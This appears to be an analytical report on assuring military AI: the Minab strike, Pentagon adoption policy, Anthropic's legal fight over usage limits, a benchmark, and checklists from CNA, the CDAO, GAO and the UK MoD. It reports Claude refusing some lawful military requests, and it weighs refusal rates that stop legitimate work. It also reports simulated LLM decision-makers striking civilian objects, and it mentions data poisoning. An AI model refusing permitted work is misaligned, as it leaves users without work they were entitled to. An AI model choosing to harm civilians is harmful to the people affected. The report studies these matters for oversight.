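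Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

Speed has not clearly won the Iran war. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of these officials, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders have mistaken the pace and scale of strikes for victory.

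### Models that change faster than reviews

The January strategy calls for using the newest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute, and lists test and evaluation among the possible blockers. The strategy justifies this on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which here means a model that does not fully do what its users intend.

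This argument has some merit, because an old model makes mistakes that a newer one would avoid, and a force that spends a year on paperwork accepts those mistakes in the meantime. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May it increased the number of authorised suppliers of advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but did not assign the work to any office or provide money for it.

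If each of eight suppliers released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would receive 32 a year. If each review took 90 days, about eight would be under way at any time, and most models would have a successor by the time their reviews ended. Reviewers could save time by testing a model before its public release, but only if the supplier let them.

A new version can also fail at something the old one did well. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Current models would score differently, but the range is so wide that nobody should assume one model's test results hold for another.

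### Who supplies the protection against misuse

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The January strategy then called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

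According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic limits Claude's use because it believes that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. The Pentagon's main concern was that commanders could not be sure Claude would do a lawful task when they needed it. According to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic later resolved those refusals, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment.

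In early 2026 the government named Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. The company challenged both designations, with opposite results:

- In August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found one of them unlawful. That law is mainly about adversaries who might sabotage a system. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.
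- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That law covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, on the ground that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk.

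The appeals court delayed the effect of its decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

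For a checklist, the courts' answer matters less than who supplies the protection. There are three candidates, and none is sufficient alone.

A vendor can train refusals into the model, so they apply even when no supervisor is watching, and the vendor knows better than anyone where the model is unreliable. But the vendor cannot see most classified uses, and the refusals sometimes stop legitimate work. If a model refuses 2 per cent of lawful requests, an analyst who makes 50 a day will get about one refusal a day. If someone has measured that rate, a commander can plan for refusals by having a second model or a person as a backup.

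The force can limit accounts, keep logs and issue orders. It sees how the model is actually used and has to answer for that use. However, the protection is meant to prevent misuse by the force itself, which in this case had just dismissed most of the people whose job was to consider the risk to civilians.

The law applies regardless of who built the model, but a model can be bad at a lawful use. American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, so under an "any lawful use" contract, the department decides through its own tests whether a language model is good enough to control one. The Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive some of those tests. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a company should not be able to veto lawful operations, but this argument would be more persuasive if the department had replaced Anthropic's restrictions with its own protections that outsiders could examine.

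At a minimum, the form should record who supplies each protection. If an official wrote in 2025, "The model refuses to choose targets by itself," and the unit then switched to another supplier's model without that restriction, the unchanged form would list a protection that no longer existed.

### A benchmark of models at war

Drinkall tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In 90 simulated crises set in three regions, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 acted for the countries involved and chose military actions over many turns. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and on objects with both civilian and military uses, and gave actions a score for simulated civilian casualties.

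Every model struck civilian objects in the simulations, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The models tested are old, and Claude was not among them. No human reviewed their choices, and the study does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The absolute figures are therefore of little use for judging Maven, but the comparisons are more informative. Swapping one model for another changed the number of civilian strikes by a factor of almost four, which is a good reason to repeat tests after a swap even when the screen and instructions stay the same. Given the rise over time, testing only single questions could also miss the worst behaviour.

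A benchmark for Maven should more closely match the work its staff do. Testers could copy an old target database, find or plant 100 sites that have changed from military to civilian use, and count how many the software flags. They could then give the same list to reviewers using the software under realistic time limits. If anyone had run the first test before February, it would have shown whether Maven did the check that staff expected of it.

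### Approving each use separately

The obvious remedy is to approve uses instead of models, with each approval covering one task, one model version, one source of data and one group of users. Probasco and colleagues recommend something similar, in which a commander would authorise a decision-support system for a particular time, place and context, and end its use when conditions change. They cite the Close-In Weapons System, a naval gun system that crews may set to fire by itself only under strict conditions.

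The table applies the idea to one language model on a targeting staff. The tests and limits are invented.

| Use | Test before approval | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Translate intercepted messages | Linguists grade 300 translations, some of them messages written to deceive. | The analyst also sees the original. Nobody adds a target on the strength of a translation alone. |
| Find outdated records | Testers plant 100 sites that have changed use. | A site with no flag still needs a recent image. |
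| Rank possible targets | Testers plant schools and clinics among the sites and compare the ranking with one by experienced staff. | Only sites that a person has verified in the past 30 days, and no more a day than reviewers can check. |
| Draft legal arguments | Lawyers include strikes that they know to be unlawful. | The model drafts both sides. A lawyer writes the conclusion. |
| Order a strike | None yet. | Not approved. |

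The most serious objection is the amount of work. With 32 new models a year and 20 uses, there would be 640 combinations to approve. It takes about 300 error-free cases to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 per cent, so testing every combination to that standard would take about 192,000 cases a year.

But most of these tests can run automatically, and not every use needs the newest model. A staff could switch its translation tool to a new model within a week and keep the older model for ranking targets until the new one passes. The January strategy allows for this, since it requires systems whose parts can be replaced separately. It calls for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days but does not explicitly require them for every task. Approving a model separately for each use might also be faster than approving it for all uses at once, because a problem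 with legal drafting would no longer delay translation.

Keeping people within the approved uses is harder. An officer approved to use an open chat box for translation can also ask it for a ranking. Separate tools with fixed instructions would prevent most of this, and someone could read a sample of the logs each week to look for the rest. These tools would lose some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive, so staff should have a quick way to propose new ones.

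The output of one use can also become the input to another. If the text of a seemingly harmless summary goes into the ranking tool, an invented sentence in it can move a building up the target list. Each approval therefore has to state where the output may go.

Listing "find outdated records" as a separate use might not have saved the school. Anyone who looked for that use in February would have found no approval and no such tool. But Bloomberg's sources said it is not uncommon for staff to form their own idea of what such software does, whatever the contract terms. Staff would probably have kept that idea despite a line in a form, but they might have dropped it if the date of the last verification had been displayed beside every target.

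Approval by use also depends on the commander being able to withdraw an approval, but a staff that has shrunk from 2,000 people to 20 cannot do the old work by hand. As with the drone operator whose software fails, the approval needs to state what people can do without the software. Here that is the number of targets a day the remaining staff can handle, and the campaign plan should allow for that number.

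## American question lists and the audit of October 2026

When each use of a language model needs its own approval, someone has to decide what to ask, perhaps hundreds of times a year. Two American organisations have published very different tools to help with this. The research organisation CNA collected as many legal and ethical worries about autonomous systems as it could find and turned them into 565 questions. The Pentagon built a web application that sorts its questions by project stage and by job. In October 2026, government auditors reported that the Pentagon had finished only a little over half of its planned work on responsible AI.

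### CNA's 565 questions

The US Navy sponsored the CNA study *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) to learn which decisions people should keep and which they could hand to a machine. The Navy already had a list of topics from a group of experts, but the study drew instead on almost 200 documents, including targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, papers on facial recognition and reports by campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons.

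This gave them 4,641 concerns. They removed duplicates, concerns unrelated to autonomy or to law and ethics, and anything nobody could measure, test or act on. Some of the defence specialists who reviewed the result objected to questions that contradicted their organisations' positions. CNA kept those questions because it wanted a full record of people's concerns and had no authority to settle the disagreements.

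CNA did not rank the questions. Stumborg and colleagues argue that importance depends on the mission, and that the number of documents raising a concern is a poor guide to it. For example, only two of the documents mentioned whether a machine can recognise a surrender. The argument is fair, but users must still work out which of the 565 questions matter.

The questions fall into 13 groups. The table below sorts the groups by the four central checklist questions and paraphrases one CNA question in each row.

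| Checklist question | CNA's groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Where and against whom | Mission duration and geographic extent; adequacy of testing; protected persons and objects | Does an operator's choice of target expire, so that someone has to verify it again? |
| Which decisions | Degree of autonomy; necessity of autonomy | Could a non-autonomous system do the job? |
| How people work with it | Human-machine teaming; training and education; command and control; legal accountability | Are there enough operators for the number of systems? |
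| Misuse and enemy deception | No group of its own | Can the system detect an enemy's attempt to take control of it? |
| Outside the four | Common terminology; records of development; records of operation; civil and natural rights | Can an investigator trace each decision back to the sensor data and training data? |

The example in the first row is close to the fault behind the Minab school strike, although CNA had in mind a target that goes out of date during a long mission, not one that sits in a database for years. Questions about misuse and enemy action are scattered across command and control, testing, and training, so a team would have to search the whole list to find them all.

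Most of the questions are yes-or-no. One is whether a system can "recognize symbols that designate persons and objects protected from the use of force". A question about training reads, "Can all commanders and users recognize a data poisoning attack?" (Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model learns a fault.) A question about transfer of control reads, "Can the IAS determine when command and control has been transferred?", where IAS stands for intelligent autonomous system.

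The training question shows a problem with this format. In any large force, the honest answer to a question about "all commanders and users" is almost certainly no, so a project team will either exaggerate or record a failure from which the reader learns very little. A better question would be "How many of the 40 operators spotted the poisoned data in an exercise?"

A "yes" does not always mean "safe" either, so adding up the yeses would give a meaningless score. CNA asks whether a person's control amounts to mindlessly pressing a fire button, and a yes to that is a warning. It also asks whether the system can notice that an operator is too stressed to decide well and then decide without the oversight it would normally need. A yes might reassure one commander and alarm another. A third question is whether a system that loses contact can return to base. A yes can hide a weakness, as it would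 for the Russian drones that a Ukrainian unit traps by switching its jammer on and off.

### When an answer reveals a risk

If an answer is worrying, someone has to reduce the risk, accept it or decide not to use the system. Stumborg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a system can report its own malfunctions to the operator. If weather or jamming could break the link, the commander has to answer no. The commander might then arrange a second link, or use the system anyway and take responsibility for what happens. Stumborg and colleagues add that not using a system can create risks of its own.

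Developers face the same choice earlier, when they are working within a budget. CNA wants programme managers to read the whole list, discard what does not apply and divide the rest into "must have" and "nice to have". If they cannot afford a "must have", they have to find more money, relax the requirement or stop the project. Any risk the developers leave in place passes to the commander who receives the system, so the commander needs to see their answers to the questions as well as the finished product.

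CNA also designed the questions to become contract terms. "Can the system recognise a red cross?" becomes "The system shall recognise a red cross," and a supplier whose product can't do this generally does not get paid. This is stronger than most clauses in the draft Australian plan, which required only a description. But the buyer would still have to add the distance, the conditions and the acceptable miss rate. Without them, software that recognises a clean, flat red cross from 50 metres could arguably satisfy the clause even if it misses a muddy one on a moving ambulance.

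Stumborg and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon adopt the questions as an official list, publish most of it and keep it up to date. CNA (2021) still offers the report for download, but its page does not mention any project that has used the questions.

### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. CDAO drew on civilian standards for managing AI risk and on 2021 guidelines and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* describes the toolkit as an expansion of those guidelines.

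Johnson and Hanna (2024) write in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* that the toolkit was designed this way partly because existing assessments "can overwhelm a small team". Johnson was the toolkit's chief architect. The toolkit arranges its questions by life-cycle stage, from the first idea for a system to monitoring in use. A project can filter them by ethical principle, technical discipline or role, and save its answers as a file. It can also choose a short version, "LITE", that shows only the most important questions.

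Those questions are labeled "GATE", and a project team should deal with them before moving to the next stage. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* leaves it to each team to set the thresholds for its gates, because the team knows its own field. That is reasonable, but it also allows a team that is running late to set itself an easy threshold.

Every item lists who does each task, who gives final approval, and who helps, advises or receives the result. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* says this spares programme managers from having to know everything or chase experts for answers. The roles include mission commanders, data scientists, testers and lawyers. In a very small team, one person may hold several roles and may end up approving their own work.

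The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal authority. Its records can support a legal review or an application for permission to run software on military networks, and CDAO suggests using them for reviews under Directive 3000.09.

### One stage, step by step

"Ideation" is the second stage, when a team has a use in mind but hasn't built anything yet. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* divides it into five steps. Here they are for the desert image classifier that ends up in a city.

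1. **Define requirements.** The team describes the situations it expects and turns them into technical specifications. The toolkit asks for a "complete set" of these situations, which nobody can supply. But a team that tried would at least write "open desert", and might notice that all its pictures show sand.
2. **Identify risks.** One question is about the dangers of using the system for something other than its original purpose. This could bring up the city a year before the unit goes there. Others cover error rates, rare cases and effects on allies.
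3. **Write statements of concern.** These are short notes that the team tracks for the rest of the project, each with a likelihood and an impact. For the classifier, one might read: "In a city, more than four in five flags may be wrong. Likely if units move. Severe."
4. **Design to reduce the risk.** The team could collect images of cities, or make the software stop flagging outside the desert. It also has to say how it will measure whether the change makes life easier for operators and commanders.
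5. **Assign responsibility.** The team records who monitors each problem, which actions need a person's approval, how it will supervise suppliers, and whether users can understand the stated limits.

The statements of concern are the best part. A team using the Australian checklist could describe the desert accurately under item A and never return to it. A statement of concern records the worry about cities with a priority and a proposed remedy, and the worry should come up again at testing and deployment. The Australian risk matrix could do something similar, but it was in a table separate from the checklist.

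The stage has weaknesses too. Some of its roughly 40 numbered prompts, counting sub-questions, can be answered with a bare yes, such as whether the team has identified processes for dealing with misuse. The same prompt covers "compromise", which a security engineer would probably read as hacking. Nothing in this stage specifically mentions decoys or camouflage, so a team could finish it and never consider an enemy who deceives the system without accessing its software.

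### The version for generative AI

In December 2024 CDAO released a second version for generative AI, which includes large language models. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes new and revised questions, 33 additional tools, and a guide that helps a team decide at the start whether generative AI suits the job. The guide is valuable because a search box or a spreadsheet would do some jobs more reliably.

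But both versions are designed for projects. An officer who opens a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank 200 sites is not running a project, has no programme manager, and will probably never see the guide. The toolkit would help only if someone had treated the ranking as a project before the officer typed the request.

Both versions were still on CDAO's *Resources* page in 2026, the year CDAO renamed the main one the AI Assurance Toolkit. CDAO's earlier description mentioned "potential risks and ethical considerations", while the current one mentions only "potential risks". Both refer to the Pentagon's ethical principles, and the change in wording is too small to support much of a conclusion. Another CDAO page, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, prompts organisations to ask whether they are using the toolkit effectively. CDAO does not appear to have published how many projects have completed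 the toolkit, so its actual use is hard to judge.

### Coverage and attention

A longer list is more likely to include the question that matters, but the people answering it have less time for each question. Stumborg and colleagues accept that using all 565 questions every time is "clearly impractical".

Suppose a team has 40 hours for its answers, and one neglected risk will cause trouble later. The table compares three ways of spending the time. The percentages are guesses meant to illustrate the trade-off.

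| Approach | Time for each question | Chance that the crucial question reaches the team | Chance that the team then looks into it properly | Chance of finding the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 6 broad questions | 6 hours 40 minutes | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Answer all 565 | 4 minutes | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Spend a minute on each of the 565, then answer the 40 that seem relevant | 46 minutes | 86% | 70% | 60% |

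In the last row, the crucial question is on the list 95 per cent of the time and, when it is, is kept during sorting 90 per cent of the time. If it were kept only 30 per cent of the time, the chance of finding the risk would fall to about 20 per cent, hardly better than with six questions. Sorting is therefore the step that most needs a careful person, though it looks like clerical work.

CNA's grouping of its questions could mislead a team that sorts them in a hurry. CNA intends the group on protected persons and objects for systems that use force, and it assigns decision aids to the group on civil and natural rights, which is largely about bias. A team building software that ranks targets could follow this literally, drop the questions about protected persons and objects, and focus on bias. Although the software would never fire a weapon, an error in its ranking could still lead to a strike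 on a school.

The toolkit's filters speed up sorting but create a similar danger. A question labeled only "tester" may not appear on anyone's screen if the project has no tester yet. A sensible precaution would be to have one person review the unfiltered list at each stage and record any gate question the team drops and why.

With little effort, a reviewer can catch many of the old answers that people paste into long lists. If one answer in ten is false or copied from another project, a reviewer who asks for the evidence behind 20 randomly chosen answers has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one bad answer (1 − 0.9 to the power of 20). The team must not know in advance which 20 the reviewer will check.

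### An add-on, or a display

Critics often say that tools like these turn ethics into an add-on, because engineers build the system, somebody else fills in the questionnaire, and the design stays the same. Harsher critics say the questionnaire is for show.

The documents themselves give some support to the harsher version. Stumborg and colleagues write that they first wanted to help developers and commanders, then realised that the questions could also show the public how much care the Pentagon takes, a second motive they call equally important. CDAO points out that a project under scrutiny can use its toolkit records to prove quickly that it was diligent, and get back to its mission. A record made for that purpose is likely to be tidier than one made to find faults.

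A tool made with two motives can still be useful. Publishing the questions lets outsiders see what is missing, and an engineer can learn from a question regardless of why it was asked.

Assigning roles and starting early answer part of the criticism. If the data scientist has to explain the missing city images before training begins, the question is part of the engineering, and the easiest response may be to collect the images. CNA's contract terms have the same effect, because a supplier has to build whatever the buyer will test. But a project can also use a role list to keep ethics separate, by assigning every awkward item to the "AI ethics and risk specialist". The list also cannot help much if nobody holds that role.

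A record of what teams changed or dropped because of an answer would settle the matter. Johnson and Hanna include tracking responsible AI's effect on mission success as one of the toolkit's priorities, so CDAO at least intended to collect something similar.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. On 14 October 2026, it published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's use of responsible AI.

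The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Its approach to them rests on ethical principles from 2020, a 2021 memo with six "tenets", and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 efforts. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the plan. GAO also surveyed officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, gives some of the answers:

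- Four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.
- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.

The last figure may be better news than it sounds, since the questions are meant to help people find risks. A targeting project that had found none would be more worrying.

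Most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, and some were at an early stage and might reasonably not have had a monitoring plan yet.

The ten projects GAO selected cannot represent all 378. If GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 46 to 279 projects. Because GAO chose the cases, even that range understates the uncertainty. A random sample of 60 would have reduced the margin of error to about 11 percentage points either way.

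The survey also measures adoption of the tenets rather than harm, and a tool can be safe or dangerous whether or not its team followed all six. An official who answered "don't know" may have been unaware of somebody else's monitoring plan. The audit is therefore mainly evidence about whether people complete the process, and it offers little evidence about whether the process changes designs, operators' behaviour or the number of people hurt. Still, if the official answering for a project does not know whether anyone will monitor the system in use, the commander who receives it may not know either.

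In February 2026, CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts. That is one person for every 126 reported uses, compared with one for every 38 at full strength. The armed services and agencies do most of the work themselves, so the division was never supposed to check each project. But they depend on it for advice, and officials told GAO that better access to expertise would help them.

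A council where the services and agencies discuss such problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. With so few staff, writing new guidance apparently left less time to help people apply existing guidance. Four organisations told GAO that they had difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

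### The Pentagon's response and the cost of delay

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out its duties and how often it meets, and that it deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report. There is reason to doubt that it will follow through, because officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised.

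GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on older recommendations, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports. One was to set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but GAO had received nothing further by September 2025.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Officials who depart from them are therefore not necessarily breaking a rule. The January 2026 strategy also changed the emphasis of "responsible AI" by tying it to models without supplier limits on lawful military use.

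Defense Secretary Hegseth responds to calls for more caution by arguing that moving too slowly is the greater danger. CDAO and GAO accept that speed matters, but they argue that responsible AI makes adoption faster because troops will use tools they trust. The experiment with West Point cadets offers a little evidence for this, although it also suggests that a false claim of testing could lead troops to adopt a bad tool faster.

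Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and what it finds. Suppose new software for spotting ambushes would save two soldiers a month, but there is a one in ten chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 40 people before anyone noticed.

| Review | Expected deaths from the delay | Chance of finding the fault, if there is one | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
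| Three months, every question | 6 | 50% | 2 |
| Two weeks, gate questions only | 1 | 40% | 1.6 |

With these invented figures, Hegseth's argument holds against the long review but not the short one. The result would change if the fault were more likely or more deadly, and nobody knows either figure in advance. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although the delay kills the force's own soldiers, while a fault may mostly kill civilians on the other side. Officials who count only their own side's deaths will therefore choose less review.

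The table is based on a review that starts when the software is ready. If a team answers most of the questions while engineers are still designing and building the system, answering them takes working hours but adds hardly any delay. This is the strongest practical argument for starting early, and it makes leaving the seven posts empty look like a poor saving even to someone who cares only about speed.

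## Compulsory reviews: British policy JSP 936 and American Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit is voluntary, so a team can record a bad answer and carry on. In Britain, JSP 936 requires every defence AI project to get approval at a level that matches its ethical risk. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, once before development and again before use. A reviewer who can reject a project gives the team a reason to fix faults early, but also a reason to describe the project in a way that makes the review easier or avoids it.

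### What a British project has to write down

A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook for all the British armed services and the civilians who work with them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is Part 1 of JSP 936. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. It covers weapons, software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, planning tools, and language models used in personnel work. It leaves out search engines, predictive text, and common office tools whose output carries little risk.

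The table sorts some of its demands by the four central checklist questions.

| Question | What the project has to do |
|---|---|
| Where and against whom | Define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably, limit its use by place, time or function, and keep checking that it is still inside those limits. Identify everyone it could affect, including civilians and targets. |
| Which decisions | Analyse which tasks go to people and which to the AI, in every mode. If the AI gives advice, the team should also identify what other information the operator has. |
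| How people work with it | State where people are involved and who is accountable, for each agreed setting. Involve users in development and testing. |
| Misuse and enemy deception | Analyse the threats, including misleading inputs and poisoned data, and report any remaining weakness to the official who owns the risk. |

The rules on context are the strongest. For the desert classifier, the team would have to define open desert as the approved setting and tell its operators, and someone would have to notice when a unit left the desert. The rules on decisions are weaker, because no clause requires a team to record whether a decision is reversible or how long the operator has to make it.

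The policy's "must" requirements are also less strict than they sound. A cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A team that cannot comply has to assess the extra risk and manage it. This flexibility is sensible for a new policy, but it lets a project run for years on a plan to comply later.

### How the risk rating picks the approver

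Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Minor and moderate risks stay with the organisation that runs the project, such as the Army. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, for instance the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. A cheap project can therefore go to ministers, which would rarely happen if referral depended only on budget.

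The approval level depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and working as intended. This understates the risk if a safeguard might fail or be switched off. Suppose an armed version of the desert classifier has a 20 per cent chance of causing a wrongful strike in a year if units can take it anywhere, and a 1 per cent chance if a software boundary keeps it in the desert. The form would show 1 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a crew switches the boundary off, the true figure is 2.9 per cent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), nearly three times as high, and the official who approved the system may have been more junior than that risk required.

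A better rule would be to show each project's rating with and without its safeguards, and to have someone outside the project test any safeguard that lowers the level of approval needed. Using only the rating without safeguards would be worse than the current rule, since almost every weapon would then need approval at the highest level.

JSP 936 also requires development or use to halt if severe harm is happening or imminent, or if the risk is catastrophic, until the risk is manageable. The clause does not specify who must give the order. A captain who sees the software malfunctioning at sea can presumably switch it off, but it is less clear who would halt its use across the fleet.

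### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. Each organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement on AI ethics, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. When an AI system moves between organisations, the receiving RAISO must understand and accept the risk. Australia's Accountable Officer has a similar duty, but a RAISO may answer for an entire navy rather than one capability.

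The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the RAISOs' first year, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative". RAISOs set up the procedures and arrange training, but they do not certify systems. Project leaders manage most risks locally and pass the serious ones upwards. The power to refuse approval therefore lies with whoever approves at the level the project's rating requires, and a RAISO may never see a project whose own team rates it as minor.

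The report lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. The report calls the whole effort "formative". Most convincingly, it admits that the officers all describe the same main problem in their statements, a shortage of qualified and experienced people. This shortage matters because even an approver with the power to refuse needs someone who can judge the test results.

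The report is decent evidence that the ministry has set up a process, but very little evidence that the process changes anything, because it gives no count of projects rated, restricted, refused or halted. Its summary refers to recommendations, but the published version doesn't list them.

### The unpublished toolkit

The instructions for rating a risk belong in Part 2 of JSP 936. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) describe an early version with two stages. A team first answers five questions, then uses longer question sheets and a library of examples to judge the benefits and risks. If the risk is medium or higher, the team consults specialists. A high risk also needs more senior approval. The team records all this in a log.

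*The UK's AI Principles*, a public training card for developers, reproduces the fifth question, which is how the system might fail and what would follow. It prompts the team to describe both misuse and "disuse", meaning the likely effect of not using the system. The Australian checklist has no prompt about disuse. Such a prompt is useful because failing to use a good ambush detector can also lead to deaths.

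In November 2025, *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies the cards, still described Part 2 as unavailable to the public. No public version appears to have come out by December 2026. The ministry had a reason to wait while it was still revising the toolkit, but the questions would tell an enemy very little, and CNA published all 565 of its own. The secrecy mostly affects suppliers and outside critics, who cannot see where "moderate" ends and "major" begins. Even the public text uses its ratings inconsistently. It has five, but requires project heads to inform their RAISO of "medium or high risk" projects, and neither term is among the five.

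In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas in which JSP 936 is hard to put into practice, including evidence management and human-AI interaction. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises their conclusion that the policy is a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational capability. They analysed the policy's text rather than a sample of projects, so their paper shows where teams are likely to struggle but not how often.

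### ATRACT: one project writes its own questions

The British ATRACT project is building a drone system that helps medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, adds beneficence, justice and non-maleficence to the ministry's five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability.

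The short form has one row for each of these eight headings. The team enters a date and the part of the project concerned, then ticks "yes", "partial", "no" or "N/A". Lee and colleagues call this form quantitative, although it contains no measurements. A "yes" means only that the team has completed that section of the longer record. The team could correctly tick "yes" for "Reliability" even if the record showed that the drone misses a third of the wounded.

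The longer record is where the project's own knowledge comes in. Some of its prompts are ones that a general policy would be unlikely to include:

- Could flying the drone make an enemy attack on the medics more likely?
- Can it warn medics about their surroundings without becoming a source of intelligence, which might breach the Geneva Conventions?
- Does it rank a badly wounded civilian above a less seriously wounded ally?
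- Can a medic repeat the assessment and update a casualty's status?

Other prompts, such as "Ensure high-quality data is used," are as vague as anything in the Australian checklist. A useful entry might read as follows, with results invented for illustration: "In 200 trials with volunteers, the system ranked 14 urgent casualties too low. Ten of them were under blankets. Medics must check anyone who is covered."

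However, the form has no pass mark or space for a signature, and nobody outside the team can reject an answer. The drone's developers are probably the best people to think of the blanket problem, but the least suited to decide whether 14 errors in 200 are acceptable. In a compulsory review, the project could therefore write most of the questions and an outsider could judge the answers.

### Which American weapons need senior review

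Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and its senior review applies only to some of those. By default, an autonomous weapon needs the review. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people
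- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The directive as a whole also leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system.

The automatic mode in which Patriot fired at the F/A-18 in 2003 would probably fall under the exemption for defending crewed bases, because an operator can intervene, the attacks arrive fast, and the targets are missiles and aircraft. Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic tests and a legal review. The exemption makes sense against a salvo of missiles, but it also seems to cover crewed aircraft, because they count as equipment.

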